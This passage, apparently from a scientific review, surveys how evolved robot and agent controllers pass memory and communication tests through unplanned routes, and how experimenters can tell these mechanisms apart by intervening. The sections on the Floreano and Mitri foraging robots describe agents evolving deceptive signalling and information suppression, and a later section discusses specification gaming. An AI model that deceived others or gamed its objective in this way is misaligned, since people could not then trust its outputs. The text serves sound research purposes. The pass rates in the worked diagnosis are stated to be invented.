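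Another precaution is to use a network that cannot hold activity for long. Ellefsen and colleagues used feed-forward networks, which have no loops, for their food and poison experiment. Signals move from the input through three hidden layers to the output, one layer per time step, so the trace of an input is gone after a few steps. Whatever the reason for this design, anything the network retained for longer had to be in its weights. If the earlier networks that followed the alternation of food and poison had the same design, they too must have kept the last result as a changed weight or as a signal still moving through the layers.

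The amount a network has to learn also matters. Tonelli and Mouret (2013), in *On the Relationships between Generative Encodings, Regularity, and Learning Abilities*, evolved plastic networks that had to learn which of four levers to press for each of four lights. There are $4^4 = 256$ possible sets of associations, or eight bits of information. Storing these eight bits in neural activity would take the equivalent of eight bistable neurons, each with its own connections to the lights, levers and reward. Storing them in changing weights is much more convenient, since each connection from a light to a lever can record one part of the answer.

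Tonelli and Mouret gave the changeable weights new random values before each set of associations. They do not describe also clearing the neural activity, or evolving networks without plasticity, so the evidence against carried-over activity is indirect. But storing the associations in activity instead of weights is far less plausible here than in a task with one bit to remember.

In *Learning to acquire novel cognitive tasks with evolution, plasticity and meta-meta-learning* (Miconi, 2021), a network has 400 trials to learn a task from its errors. In each trial, it receives two binary signals one after the other and must give a binary answer, such as whether the signals are the same. Miconi intended the network's activity to hold the two signals during a trial and its weights to hold the rule that connects them to the answer.

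The evolved networks learned the same-or-different task even though Miconi had withheld it and its opposite during evolution, which supports the claim that they could learn an unfamiliar task. However, the program reset neural activity only at the start of the 400 trials, so activity could have carried the task's rule from one trial to the next. A single neuron with Miconi's time constant of 0.1 seconds would lose practically all of its state during a one-second trial, but a network of 70 interconnected neurons can sustain activity for much longer. The plasticity rule may well account for the learning, as Miconi holds, but the design alone doesn't rule out a contribution from activity.

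### When leftover activity gives the answer away

Sometimes an agent can use the leftover activity to infer what the experimenter meant it to find out from the current trial. In the experiment with alternating food and poison, a trace of the last reward was enough to predict the next item.

A controller can use information from an earlier trial only if some trace of it lasts into the next trial and the trials are related in a way that makes the trace useful. Resetting neural activity between trials stops the controller from carrying information over in that activity, but a network with plastic weights could still keep the trace in its weights.

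Resetting a network's neurons to zero before each series of trials can, in principle, let it use their later activity as a clock. In Blynel and Floreano's track experiment, a 45-second clock would have been enough to tell when the reward changed ends. The neurons had time constants of at most seven seconds, so a neuron whose activity simply decayed would have kept less than 0.2% of it after 45 seconds. A circuit of several neurons might have kept time, though the typical robot in that experiment did not do this. Phattanasri and colleagues made a clock less useful by changing the environment after the third, fourth or fifth trial, chosen at random.

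The same possibility exists on a larger scale in Tonelli and Mouret's experiment. Each evolutionary run used a fixed collection of association sets. If the sets also came in a fixed order, activity left over from one set could have indicated which came next, and the network could then have produced answers that evolution had built in. Tonelli and Mouret tested the best network from each run on all 256 sets, which was a good safeguard because built-in answers would have been of little use on sets not used in that network's evolution.

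### Whether fixed-weight networks learn

Neural network researchers often use "learning" for lasting changes in connection weights and "memory" for persistent activity. By that convention, the fixed-weight networks in the food and reward tasks did not learn, and Blynel puts "learning" in quotation marks. Phattanasri and colleagues disagree. They regard learning as an improvement in behaviour through experience, and leave its mechanism to be investigated.

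Mathematics gives them some support. The activity $n_t$ and weights $w_t$ of a plastic network can be written as one list of numbers, $m_t = (n_t, w_t)$, which changes according to a single rule:

$$m_{t+1} = M(m_t, o_t)$$

The rule is the same whichever of these numbers are called weights. With enough neurons, a CTRNN can approximate the behaviour of a very wide class of such systems for a limited time. A larger network with fixed weights can therefore imitate a smaller plastic one, with the activity of some of its neurons changing as the smaller network's weights would. Phattanasri and colleagues cite Cotter and Conwell's 1990 paper *Fixed-weight networks can learn* among the earlier demonstrations.

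Weights can also change without storing anything for long. *Evolving spike timing dependent plasticity for single trial learning in robots* (2003) points to evolved robots whose weights kept changing as the robot moved and never settled. Blynel and Floreano also note that plastic networks don't necessarily retain what they have acquired.

Even so, the distinction between fixed-weight and plastic networks can matter in practice. Blynel and Floreano evolved both kinds for another task, in which a robot had to switch on a light and then drive to it. Both kinds succeeded in an arena with white walls. Grey walls were harder for the sensors to detect, and the fixed-weight robots completed the task in about a third of trials with them. With black walls, they completed it in about one in 20. The plastic robots slowed down but could still do the task. The plastic networks also worked on a real robot,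 where the fixed-weight ones failed.

Plasticity had done worse on the earlier task of remembering the reward's location, which only one of ten plastic runs solved reliably. These results are not enough to conclude that plasticity is better for adapting and activity better for remembering, because the plastic networks had other features that may have helped them adapt. They started every life with random weights, so evolution had already selected them for organising themselves from unfamiliar starting points. Their sensory neurons were also connected to one another, which Blynel and Floreano mention as a possible advantage.

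A purely behavioural definition of learning, by contrast, includes too much. Phattanasri and colleagues describe an evolved walking machine that starts with its legs in an awkward position. Its walking improves with each step as feedback from the legs corrects the rhythm. This improvement comes from interaction with the world, yet few people would say that the machine is learning to walk. The researchers suggest that there may be no natural boundary between learning and other changes in behaviour, and that an agent's behaviour changes over many timescales, from milliseconds to a lifetime.

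Researchers who train networks by other methods have also used fixed-weight learning on purpose. *Computational models of learning and synaptic plasticity* (2024) describes an experiment by Wang and colleagues (2018) in which a recurrent network repeatedly chose between two actions, each with an unknown probability of reward. The probabilities changed after a fixed number of trials. A reinforcement learning algorithm slowly adjusted the weights over many such problems and was then switched off. The network could still adapt its choices to a new pair of probabilities, using only its activity.

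This is recurrent meta-reinforcement learning, in which a training algorithm slowly changes a network's weights until the network can adapt quickly without further weight changes. The evolutionary experiments have the same structure, with selection in place of the training algorithm. The 2024 review treats the fast adaptation as real learning and as a possible explanation for how animals become quicker at solving new problems of a familiar type, an effect Harlow reported in 1949.

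The same question of definition arises for large language models, which can pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt while their weights stay fixed. This is usually called in-context learning. Unlike the evolved networks, a typical language model can still refer back to the examples when it answers, like a robot that can still see the light at the junction and doesn't have to remember it.

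## Passing communication tests through unplanned channels

The agents described so far had to recover something about their own past. In a communication test, the experimenter instead gives a fact to one agent, the sender, and scores the pair on whether a second agent, the receiver, acts on it. A high score naturally suggests that the sender signalled the fact to the receiver.

### Signals and cues

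A high score on a communication test doesn't establish that the receiver relies on the sender's signal for its information. The signal must be shown to change what the receiver does, which an experimenter can check by jamming it or replaying an old one. The experimenter must also rule out other ways for the receiver to get the information, such as sensing where the sender is or when it arrives.

A receiver may respond to a sender without receiving a signal. *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests* (Mitri, Floreano and Keller, 2009) uses "signal" for a trait or behaviour that selection has shaped to regulate the passing of information, and "cue" for something that gives information away inadvertently. An animal that finds food by watching where others feed is using a cue.

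*Nectar of the Bots* (Fox and Bullock, 2022) builds the same idea into a definition of referential communication, which is communication about some state of affairs. The sender's behaviour must have the function of adapting the receiver to that state of affairs, and the receiver's response must have the function of being adapted. The paper defines a behaviour's function as whatever it did for an agent's ancestors that caused their genes to spread. A poker player who rubs his nose when bluffing informs his opponents, but this isn't communication, because informing them is not the habit's function. Under the same definition, an alarm call counts as communication even if nobody hears it.

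On this definition, watching one generation isn't always enough to distinguish a signal from a cue, because the difference depends on evolutionary history. How signals evolve is an old puzzle, since a signal and the response to it are each useless without the other. *Evolving Communication without Dedicated Communication Channels* (Quinn, 2001) describes two ways this can happen, and both have occurred in evolved robots. Agents may already respond to a cue, which selection then turns into a signal. Or a signal may evolve because it triggers a response that exists for another reason, as when male water mites court females by making vibrations like those of prey.

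### Food, poison and blue light

In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007) put colonies of ten simulated robots in an arena three metres square, with food near one corner and poison near the opposite one. Both gave off the same red light, and a robot could tell them apart only by driving onto the disc of paper underneath. Over ten one-minute trials, it gained a point for every 50 milliseconds on the food and lost one for the same time on the poison.

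Each robot also had a ring of blue light that the other robots could see, and it could switch the light on without penalty. But attracting other robots was a disadvantage, because only eight could feed at once and they sometimes pushed one another away.

Floreano and colleagues evolved colonies of either ten identical robots or ten unrelated ones, and bred each new generation from either the best 20% of colonies or the best 20% of individual robots. They ran each of the four combinations 20 times, with 100 colonies evolving for 500 generations in each run, and repeated the whole experiment with the blue lights disabled.

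| Colony | Parents of the next generation | Effect of blue lights on colony performance | Where robots lit up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical robots | Best colonies | Better | Near the food (12 runs) or the poison (8 runs) |
| Identical robots | Best individuals | Better | Near the food or the poison |
| Unrelated robots | Best colonies | Better | Near the food or the poison |
| Unrelated robots | Best individuals | Worse | Away from the food |

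The evidence for communication under the first regime is good, because Floreano and colleagues measured how the robots responded to light as well as how they emitted it. Robots evolved to approach blue light in all 12 runs where they lit up near the food, and to avoid it in seven of the eight where they lit up near the poison.

Signalling near the food worked better, with an average performance of 259.6 compared with 197.0 for signalling near the poison. Yet no run in the first regime changed from one system to the other during the last 200 generations. A robot that changed only its signal would have misled its colony, and one that changed only its response would have misread the colony's signals. In the second and third regimes, robots used the poison signal only about a fifth of the time they detected poison, compared with four fifths in the first, and four runs switched to signalling food.

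In the last regime, unrelated robots competed as individuals and evolved what Floreano and colleagues call deceptive signalling. They tended to light up far from the food, and their colonies did worse than colonies with no lights. Yet in 17 of 20 runs, robots were attracted to blue light. It is hard to see why selection would favour approaching a light that other robots tend to switch on far from the food.

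### How crowding made the light informative

Floreano and colleagues suggested that the attraction was left over from an earlier stage of evolution. At first, robots lit up at random. Once they had evolved to find the food and stay there, most of the light came from the robots crowded around it, so approaching blue light was a good way to find food. Their 2007 paper supported this only by mentioning unpublished data, but Mitri and colleagues published a full test in 2009.

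The researchers made each robot's light come on at random half the time, wherever the robot was. A single light therefore carried no information about food, but the lights together could still reveal where the food was if robots gathered there. As a rough calculation, suppose five of the ten robots are feeding and the other five are spread over the rest of the arena. On average, 2.5 lights are on in each group. Because the food area covered only 2.4% of the arena, the light per unit of area is about 40 times as strong there as elsewhere.

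From the third generation onwards, blue light was significantly more intense near the food than elsewhere, which made it a cue to the food's location. After generation 9, the robots were significantly attracted to blue light.

Mitri and colleagues also measured how much the light revealed. They divided each robot's view into four quarters and ranked them by brightness. If $p_q$ is the share of time steps in which the food lay in the quarter ranked $q$, the information in the light is

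$$I = \frac{H_{\max} - H}{H_{\max}}, \qquad H = -\sum_{q=1}^{4} p_q \ln p_q$$

where $H_{\max} = \ln 4$ is the uncertainty when the food is equally likely to be in any quarter. $I$ is 0 if brightness says nothing about the food's direction and 1 if it settles it.

In a second experiment, the robots' use of their lights could evolve, and unrelated robots competed as individuals. By generation 16, before any strategy for using the lights had evolved, $I$ had risen to about 0.12. If the food was in the brightest quarter more often than chance and equally likely to be in each of the other three, this value would mean it was in the brightest quarter about 52% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

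The attention was bad for the robots at the food because it brought competitors. They evolved to light up less, especially near the food, and $I$ fell sharply between generations 16 and 46. By the last ten generations, 61.5% of robots never lit up near the food. Selection had turned the light from a cue into a behaviour that regulated information, here by withholding it.

But the light never stopped carrying information about the food. Mitri and colleagues explain that as the light became less informative, robots responded to it less, so a robot that lit up at the food lost less by doing so. Selection against lighting up there therefore weakened, and mutation kept some robots that did so in the population (11.2% lit up more than half the time at the food). The direct evidence for this explanation is modest. The correlation between the robots' attraction to light and the selection against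 lighting up near food averaged only 0.13 and was significant in 11 of the 20 runs.

In another experiment, the mutation rate was 100 times lower in the second half of evolution. Robots lit up a third less often near the food, but the light was just as informative because they had also become better foragers, so a larger crowd gathered there.

The 2007 paper describes the behaviour as deception, and the 2009 paper describes similar behaviour as suppression. "Suppression" probably fits better, at least for the later experiment. A robot that is dark at the food and lit elsewhere could be deceiving others by drawing them away, or merely suppressing information by failing to draw them in. $I$ doesn't distinguish the two, because it would also be high if light reliably pointed away from the food. But the robots remained slightly attracted to blue light until generation 500, and selection would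 hardly have maintained that attraction if the light had mostly misled them.

Some robots also reportedly hid their light behind the food, but this comes from a personal communication and does not appear in either paper. If the report is accurate, those robots controlled the information by where they stood instead of by switching the light off. Counting how often the lights were on would not reveal this, but $I$ would, because it depends on the light that other robots perceived.

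### Robots with no signalling equipment

Floreano and colleagues gave their robots a dedicated communication channel and watched how they used it. Quinn deliberately left one out, so the robots were not exploiting a loophole when they communicated without it. Quinn argued that a model can't explain how communication began if it includes behaviours that can only serve as signals and sensors that can only detect those signals, because neither would be useful before communication existed.

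Quinn's simulated Khepera robots had two wheels and eight proximity sensors with a range of about 5 cm. Each pair started within sensor range and had ten seconds to move 25 cm together without colliding or losing contact. The robots were round, so neither could sense which way the other was facing. One had to lead and the other follow, but both came from the same population and nothing assigned the roles. In 27 of 30 runs, Quinn evolved pairs that consistently scored above 0.975 out of 1.

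In the run that Quinn analysed, both robots begin by turning anticlockwise. The first to face its partner moves up close and rocks back and forth. The partner keeps turning until it faces the first robot, then reverses away. The first robot follows, so the robot that aligned second becomes the leader.

Quinn traced this through the network. As a robot turns, the sensor in front of its left wheel normally detects the partner first. If the partner is so close that this sensor stays saturated for three time steps, a neuron fires and the robot reverses. If the partner is further away, a sensor nearer the front responds before that can happen, and the robot moves forward, coming close enough to make its partner reverse.

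By generation 20, the robots just drove straight ahead. Between generations 50 and 100, they evolved to avoid collisions, but pairs that met head-on got stuck, edging towards each other and backing off. Around generation 110, some robots began to reverse after a partner had stayed close for a while, and the partner, which drove forward by default, followed. Approaching a partner to trigger the reversal became useful only after that, so the response evolved before the signal, as with the water mites.

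In *The origins of communication revisited*, Arranz, Noble and Silverman (2011) repeated the task with different sensors and with simple rules in place of neural networks. A similar dance evolved, so the result doesn't depend on Quinn's particular robots. Their basic agents had no internal state, and one set of five rules performed the task perfectly. These agents can't have stored which of them had aligned first, so that information must have been in their relative positions, which served as a shared external memory.

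Arranz and colleagues doubt that the dance is communication. They compare it to a driver who comes to collect a friend, finds nobody outside and circles the block. The friend sees the car pass and goes out to wait for its return. The two are coordinated, but the driver has sent no signal. A habit of honking three times would be a signal. Arranz and colleagues therefore looked for something equivalent to the honk, a movement that selection had exaggerated because of its effect on the partner.

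Arranz and colleagues found that some agents with internal state evolved to rock two steps each way instead of one, but this was not a general trend, and the runs where it happened were not the most successful. They conclude that the dance is "at best a borderline case of true signalling".

Exaggeration may be too strict a test. Quinn reports that once reversal existed, robots evolved behaviour that made them more likely to be able to trigger it. This is selection for an effect on the receiver, even if the movement never became more conspicuous. A stronger objection is that the robots had little to communicate about, since they could sense each other from the start and their task never changed. Scheutz and Schermerhorn, whom Arranz and colleagues cite, found that communication brings simple foraging agents only limited benefits and can harm them in some environments. Agents that can solve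 a task by coordinating will not necessarily evolve anything more.

### How one agent conveys a location

A stronger test gives the sender information about something the receiver can't sense. Williams, Beer and Gasser ran such a test in *Evolving referential communication in embodied dynamical agents* (2008). As Fox and Bullock describe it, two agents move on a ring, each controlled by its own five-neuron CTRNN. Only the sender can sense how far away a target is, but the receiver has to reach it. The agents can sense each other only at short range.

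In the first version, the agents could move freely, and two strategies evolved. The sender either shepherded the receiver to the target or stopped near the target and waited. In both strategies, the sender's position alone guided the receiver, much as the robot in the simple T-maze stored the light's side in its position.

Williams and colleagues wanted the agents to evolve displaced communication, which is communication about something out of reach at the time, like the honeybee's waggle dance. So they confined the sender to a quarter of the ring and put the targets outside that quarter. With four possible targets, the agents evolved four distinct movement signals but did badly with targets between those four. With ten, they evolved a system that worked over the whole range.

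Campos and Froese simplified the task in 2017. Two agents with identical three-neuron networks start near one end of a line, between 0 and 0.3. The target lies between 0.5 and 1, and the sender must stay below 0.3. Each agent has a contact sensor that reads 1 if the other is within 0.4 and 0 otherwise, so at any moment the receiver gets only one bit of information about the sender. The time the agents spend in contact conveys the target's location.

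Fox and Bullock evolved new agents for this task and analysed how they did it. In one of their best networks, both agents first move away from the origin. The sender has to stop at its boundary while the receiver carries on out of range, which cancels out the differences in their starting positions. Both then turn back. The sender turns round again at a time that depends on the target's position, and this timing affects when contact resumes. The receiver times its final turn by the moment contact resumes and ends up at the target.

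In another of their networks, the pair communicated partly through the boundary that was meant to stop the sender from walking to the target. Both agents move in the negative direction, but only the receiver can go beyond the origin, so the boundary separates them even though they behave the same way.

These pairs finish close to the target so often that chance can't explain it, but a respectable average score is possible with no communication. A receiver that ignores the sender and always goes to 0.75, the middle of the target range, is on average 0.125 away. The score for one trial is 1 minus the distance, so its average score is 0.875. Fox and Bullock's fitness function gives more weight to bad trials:

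$$F = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{20} s_k / k}{\sum_{k=1}^{20} 1/k}$$

Here $s_1$ is the worst score of 20 trials and $s_{20}$ the best. For a receiver that always goes to the middle, the formula gives 0.816, the average that Fox and Bullock report for this solution. In one of the five runs they illustrate, the best agents did no better than that score for about 2,000 generations.

The two cases differ much more clearly in precision. A receiver that always goes to 0.75 finishes within 0.05 of the target in 20% of trials, while the pair that used the timing of contact did so in 99.2%.

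Later experiments required richer messages. Campos and Froese (2019), in *From embodied interaction to compositional referential communication*, moved the task into two dimensions, where the sender had to convey both distance and bearing, again without a dedicated channel. Fox and Bullock gave each of two agents the location of a different target and required both to go to the one further from the origin, so each had to send and receive at once. In *Go by Its Name*, neither agent knew where the target was, so the sender couldn't solve the task by leading the receiver there. The sender conveyed only a label, and the receiver had to explore until it found the matching place.

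### Calls that serve the caller

A planned channel can also take on an unplanned function. Nunley (2026), in *Self-Regulation through Communication in Evolved Neural Agents*, evolved pairs of agents that had to reach the right kind of cover before a predator struck. Only one agent, the sentinel, received a warning of which kind would be safe. The agents could not sense each other's positions, so only the call could carry the information between them. Each agent also heard its own call one time step later.

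More than 2,000 evolutionary runs produced 112 agents with perfect fitness, which Nunley analysed. Of these, 44 were "safety callers", which called once they had reached safe cover, and 25 were "alarm indicators", which called whenever there was a threat. Another 22 were "self-regulatory callers", which also called during a threat but needed to hear themselves to keep escaping. The table gives their average fitness with parts of the channel switched off.

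| Type of caller | Cannot hear itself | Cannot hear its partner | Hears no calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety callers | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Alarm indicators | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.39 |
| Self-regulatory callers | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.23 |

The self-regulatory callers lost more from not hearing themselves than from not hearing their partners. Each agent's call returned to its own network as an input, like a recurrent connection running through the environment. If Nunley had only switched off the whole channel, the fall from 1 to 0.23 would have seemed to measure how much the partners told each other. Nunley had sorted the agents partly by whether they needed to hear themselves, but used tests of single agents to do it, so the results in the full task are a check on the categories.

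How the alarm indicators inform their partners is less clear. A partner needs to know which cover is safe, and a call that sounds during every threat doesn't convey that. But Nunley's test averaged each agent's calls over the two kinds of cover, so an agent that called for one kind of threat and stayed silent for the other would have looked the same. Such an agent's calls would have shown its partner which cover was safe.

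### Gaming, or another medium?

Specification gaming requires an intended outcome that the experimenter didn't get. By that standard, Quinn's robots weren't gaming the specification, since movement was their only medium and Quinn wanted to know whether communication could evolve in it. Nor were the agents that used the timing of contact. Nunley's callers also used the channel to regulate themselves, but they still needed to hear their partners.

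Whether the robots that withheld light near the food were gaming the test depends on what the experimenter intended. Selection rewarded individual feeding, which the robots achieved. A biologist studying conflicts of interest got a result worth publishing. An engineer who had used the same fitness function in the hope of a cooperative swarm would have got colonies that did worse with lights than without them, and could fairly call that gaming.

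The sender that waited at the target comes closest to gaming the test. It met the requirement that the receiver get there, but not the aim of communicating about a place out of reach. It was probably still communicating, because as Fox and Bullock describe the task, only the receiver had to arrive, so going to the target did not in itself benefit the sender. If the sender evolved to wait there, it did so because waiting brought the receiver, which makes its position a signal. That inference is weaker in the version with identical networks, where a sender might move in a certain way only because the same network has to make a receiver do so.

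The same reasoning applies to the hypothetical corridor with two doors if the agent choosing a door ignores its partner's flashes and goes by where the partner is standing. If the partner scores only when the agent chooses correctly, its position probably evolved to inform the agent, and the two are communicating, though an experimenter who credited the flashes would be wrong about how. If the partner stands by the correct door because it gets food there, its position is a cue, and the pair has passed the test without communicating. The two pairs could behave identically in every trial. Hidden channels in trained networks pose the same problem, and there is usually no record of earlier generations to consult.

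## How to find out which mechanism a controller uses

Two controllers that behave identically in every ordinary trial may react differently when an experimenter interferes. A robot that stores the lamp's side in its own position will choose the wrong door if the experimenter moves the robot to the opposite wall after the lamp goes out, while one that stores it in a neuron should still choose the correct door.

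### One intervention for each route

In the notation used earlier, an agent's choice after the cue has gone depends on the environment $e_t$ (which includes its own position), its neural activity $n_t$ and its weights $w_t$. Call that choice $C(e_t, n_t, w_t)$. Suppose an experimenter runs the corridor task once with a left lamp and once with a right lamp, and saves all three quantities at the same moment in the dark stretch. The experimenter can then restart the left-lamp trial with one of the three taken from the right-lamp trial:

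$$C(e^R, n^L, w^L), \qquad C(e^L, n^R, w^L), \qquad C(e^L, n^L, w^R)$$

The first version moves the body, the second swaps the neural activity and the third swaps the weights. If only one of them makes the agent choose the right-hand door, the agent had stored the lamp's side in whatever that version changed. A simulator makes all three easy, because it can save and restore every variable. With a physical robot, anyone can move the body, but the other two swaps require access to the running network.

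To check whether a controller relies on a pattern in the order of trials, the experimenter can decide each trial by a coin toss. This is safer than shuffling a balanced block, where a controller can still beat 50% by keeping track of which trials are left. In a test of learning, the randomization has to preserve the rule to be learned. If the reward stays in one arm for five trials so that the agent can find it and return, moving it at random on every trial would make a real learner fail too.

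To test whether a controller relies on plasticity, the experimenter can set the learning rate $\eta$ to zero, which freezes the weights. To test whether it relies on communication, the experimenter can block the signal or replay one recorded when the fact it should convey was the opposite. The experimenter can also move the sender, because the receiver may be getting the answer from the sender's position.

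The table shows what to expect from a controller that relies on a single mechanism. "Reversed" means the agent makes the choice that would have been correct in the other trial, so its success rate falls far below chance.

| Intervention | Position | Order of trials | Neural activity | Changed weights | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move the body to the other side after the cue | Reversed | Same | Same | Same | Same |
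| Decide each trial by coin toss | Same | Chance | Same | Same | Same |
| Clear activity between trials | Same | Chance, if activity holds the trace | Chance, if the activity comes from an earlier trial | Same | Same |
| Swap activity after the cue | Same | Reversed, if activity holds the trace | Reversed | Same | Same |
| Freeze the weights | Same | Chance, if weights hold the trace | Same | Chance | Same |
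| Block the signal | Same | Same | Same | Same | Chance |
| Replay the opposite signal | Same | Same | Same | Same | Reversed |

If a controller reliably picks the wrong door after a swap, it must be getting information from whatever the experimenter swapped. A fall to chance is weaker evidence, because anything that confuses a controller can make it guess. This is a good reason to swap and replay where possible, instead of erasing and blocking.

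### A worked diagnosis

All the pass rates in this example are invented. An agent with a recurrent, plastic network has evolved in the corridor with two doors, where the lamp alternated between left and right. The experimenter tests it in 100 trials under each of seven conditions. If its true success rate is $p$, the standard error of the measured rate over $N$ trials is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

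The standard error of a success rate measured over 100 trials is 5 percentage points when the rate is 50% and about 2 points when it is 95%. An agent that guessed, with a 50% chance of being right on each trial, would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time.

| Condition | Correct choices in 100 trials (invented) |
|---|---|
| Lamp alternates, as it did during evolution | 97 |
| Coin toss decides the lamp | 95 |
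| Coin toss, activity cleared between trials | 96 |
| Coin toss, weights frozen | 93 |
| Coin toss, activity swapped after the lamp | 83 |
| Coin toss, body moved to the other side after the lamp | 21 |
| Coin toss, body moved and activity swapped | 5 |

The differences among the first four scores could easily be due to chance, since the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 3 points. The agent therefore doesn't depend on trial order, activity from earlier trials or changing weights, at least not enough for 100 trials to detect.

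Moving the body lowers the score to 21, almost six standard errors below chance, so the agent relies mainly on its position. If it relied on position alone, it would be wrong whenever it is normally right, and the score would fall to about 5. Something else brings it back to the correct door in some trials.

The swapped activity suggests what that was. Swapping activity and moving the body create the same conflict, in which position indicates one door and activity the other. The agent followed its position in 79 trials of one test and 83 of the other, a difference within the error. When position and activity both came from the other trial, nothing indicated the original lamp, and the score fell to 5, the mirror image of 95. The diagnosis is positional memory with a weaker internal record, the combination that Carvalho and Nolfi found in their best recurrent robot.

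The formula assumes independent trials, but an agent that carries activity over from one trial to the next may make several mistakes in a row. If it does, the experimenter should compare whole lives instead of single trials. With six comparisons, there is roughly a one in four chance that at least one will be off by two standard errors or more through luck, so a surprising result should be tested again on new trials.

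### How interventions mislead

Setting all activity to zero, which seems the simplest way to erase a memory, may lower a robot's score even if the robot has no memory to lose. The network may not have been in that state since its life began, or may never have been in it while driving down a corridor, so the robot might stop or hit a wall.

Swapping activity between two matched trials is a cleaner test because the network has been in both states before. The trials should match in time since the cue and, as closely as possible, in the robot's position, because activity also reflects what the sensors detect. One control is to swap activity between two trials with the same lamp. If this also lowers the score, the swap itself is disruptive. The equivalent control for displacement is to lift the robot and put it down elsewhere on the same side of the corridor.

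The other interventions have similar problems. Blynel and Floreano's plastic networks started with small random weights, so a robot whose weights were frozen at the start could hardly drive. Freezing the weights after the robot has learned to drive, but before it sees the cue, is a fairer test of whether they store the cue. Blocking a signal can mislead because silence may carry information. If a partner calls only when the left door is correct, silence indicates the right door, and a receiver whose signal is blocked will go right every time.

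Removing one mechanism at a time can miss redundant ones. Suppose an agent stores the lamp's side in both its position and its activity, and either is enough to choose the correct door. If the experimenter puts the agent back on the midline, it can still use its activity, and if the experimenter clears its activity, it can still use its position. The score hardly changes in either test, so the experimenter may conclude that neither store matters. The experimenter has to remove both at once to see that the agent needs at least one of them. Five possible stores have 31 combinations to remove, which takes 3,100 trials at 100 trials per combination.

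The same problem affects tests that remove parts of a network. Tehrani-Saleh and Adami (2019), in *Can Transfer Entropy Infer Information Flow in Neuronal Circuits for Cognitive Processing?*, evolved networks of on-off neurons connected by logic gates. The 98 networks that detected motion perfectly had an average of 7.9 gates, of which only 5.2 lowered performance when removed one at a time. Tehrani-Saleh and Adami call the rest redundant, but removing a single gate can't distinguish one that does nothing from one whose function another gate can perform.

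### Command neurons with and without position sensors

Looking inside the network can suggest where to intervene, but a neuron whose activity matches some feature of the world may have no effect on behaviour. *Emergence of Memory-Driven Command Neurons in Evolved Artificial Agents* (Aharonov-Barki, Beker and Ruppin, 1999) dealt with this by combining recordings with interventions.

The agents foraged on a walled grid for 150 steps. Poison was scattered all over the grid, but food appeared only in a zone in the south-western corner. Fitness was the food eaten minus the poison eaten, scaled to a maximum of 1. Every agent could sense its own square and the three squares ahead, but could identify food or poison only when standing on it. Some agents also had a sensor that gave their coordinates.

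Successful agents of both kinds switched between exploring and grazing. They explored in straight lines, ignoring items to their sides, and grazed within a small area, turning aside to check nearby items. In both kinds, the researchers found a neuron that was usually active outside the food zone and quiet inside it, so a map of its average activity showed where the food was.

To find out whether this neuron controlled the switch, Aharonov-Barki and colleagues clamped it, meaning they held its activity at a fixed value. With the neuron clamped on, the agent explored wherever it was, and with it clamped off, the agent grazed even far from food. They call this neuron a command neuron.

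They then moved the food zone to the northern wall to find out what drove the neuron. In agents with a position sensor, the activity map stayed where it was, so they still grazed in the old corner and their performance fell almost to zero. In agents without a position sensor, the map moved with the food. Their command neuron went quiet after each meal and resumed firing after a variable delay, averaging 4.7 steps, so an agent kept grazing while it was finding food and went exploring when it had found none for a while. The first kind of agent used its coordinates and the second a memory of its last meal, although their neurons had looked much the same on the original grid.

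Aharonov-Barki and colleagues also tested whether such a simple memory could explain the behaviour. They replaced the command neuron's activity with a model that stopped firing after every meal, then resumed firing at each step with probability $p$ if the agent sensed a wall and $q$ if it didn't. The best evolved agent had a fitness of 0.42, with $p$ at about 0.51 and $q$ at about 0.08. With the model in control, the highest fitness was 0.39. Clamping had shown that the neuron controlled the switch, and this test showed that a memory of the last meal, together with the wall signal, was nearly enough to operate the switch.

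The study also provides examples of misleading interventions:

- In one agent without a position sensor, the researchers clamped each internal neuron in turn to its average activity. Only the command neuron made a significant difference. But the varying activity of the other neurons together determined when the command neuron resumed firing, so the memory depended on them too.
- The program reset the network to an inactive state at the start of each life, and the command neuron was therefore quiet for the first few steps. In these agents, quiet is also the state that follows a meal. Zeroing the network in mid-life would probably make an agent graze as if it had just eaten, so an attempt to erase its memory would give it a false one.
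- Removing all the poison should have made the task easier, but it lowered performance by 10%. The random scatter of poison had helped to time the neuron's return to firing, and without it the delay was a poorer guide to how long ago the agent had eaten.

There may not be a single controlling neuron, either. When the food zone was in the middle of the grid, agents also switched between two ways of moving, but no single neuron controlled the switch.

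### Measuring information

When no single neuron stands out, information theory allows a more systematic search. The mutual information between two variables is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, measured in bits. If a lamp is equally likely to be on the left or the right, a perfect record of its side has one bit of mutual information with the lamp's actual side.

A plain correlation between neural activity and the world doesn't establish memory. Marstaller, Hintze and Adami (2012), in *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks*, give the example of a digital camera, whose internal state matches the scene only because the light coming in determines it. Their measure therefore leaves out whatever the sensors currently show:

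$$R = I(E:M \mid S) = H(E \mid S) - H(E \mid S, M)$$

Here $E$ is the feature of the environment, $M$ is the network's internal state, and $S$ is the current sensor readings. $H(E \mid S)$ is the uncertainty about the feature that remains when the sensor readings are known, and $H(E \mid S, M)$ is the uncertainty that remains when the internal state is also known.

In the simple T-maze, a robot that stores the light's side in a neuron has the same sensor readings at the junction whichever side the light was on, so $R$ is 1 bit. A wall follower senses the wall on the light's side, which leaves no uncertainty about where the light was, so $R$ is 0. A robot with both kinds of memory also has an $R$ of 0 as long as it senses the wall, because its internal record adds no information to its sensor readings. To detect that record, the experimenter would have to measure $R$ where the wall is out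 of range, or move the robot before measuring.

Marstaller and colleagues evolved agents to catch small blocks and avoid large ones as the blocks fell diagonally. A gap between the agent's sensors made many readings ambiguous, so the agent had to compare readings from different moments. They ran evolution 200 times with networks of logic gates and 200 times with more conventional neural networks. They also measured $R$ in 100,000 random networks of each type to find out how much information a network holds by chance.

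Average $R$ rose as the logic-gate networks evolved, and its correlation with fitness at the end of the runs was 0.55. Across the conventional networks, the correlation was −0.10 and not significant, although the best one made 77 of 80 decisions correctly. A high $R$ shows that a network holds information about the world, but the experimenter still has to intervene to find out whether the network uses it. $R$ also measures only information about the features the experimenter chose, here four yes-or-no facts such as whether the block was large.

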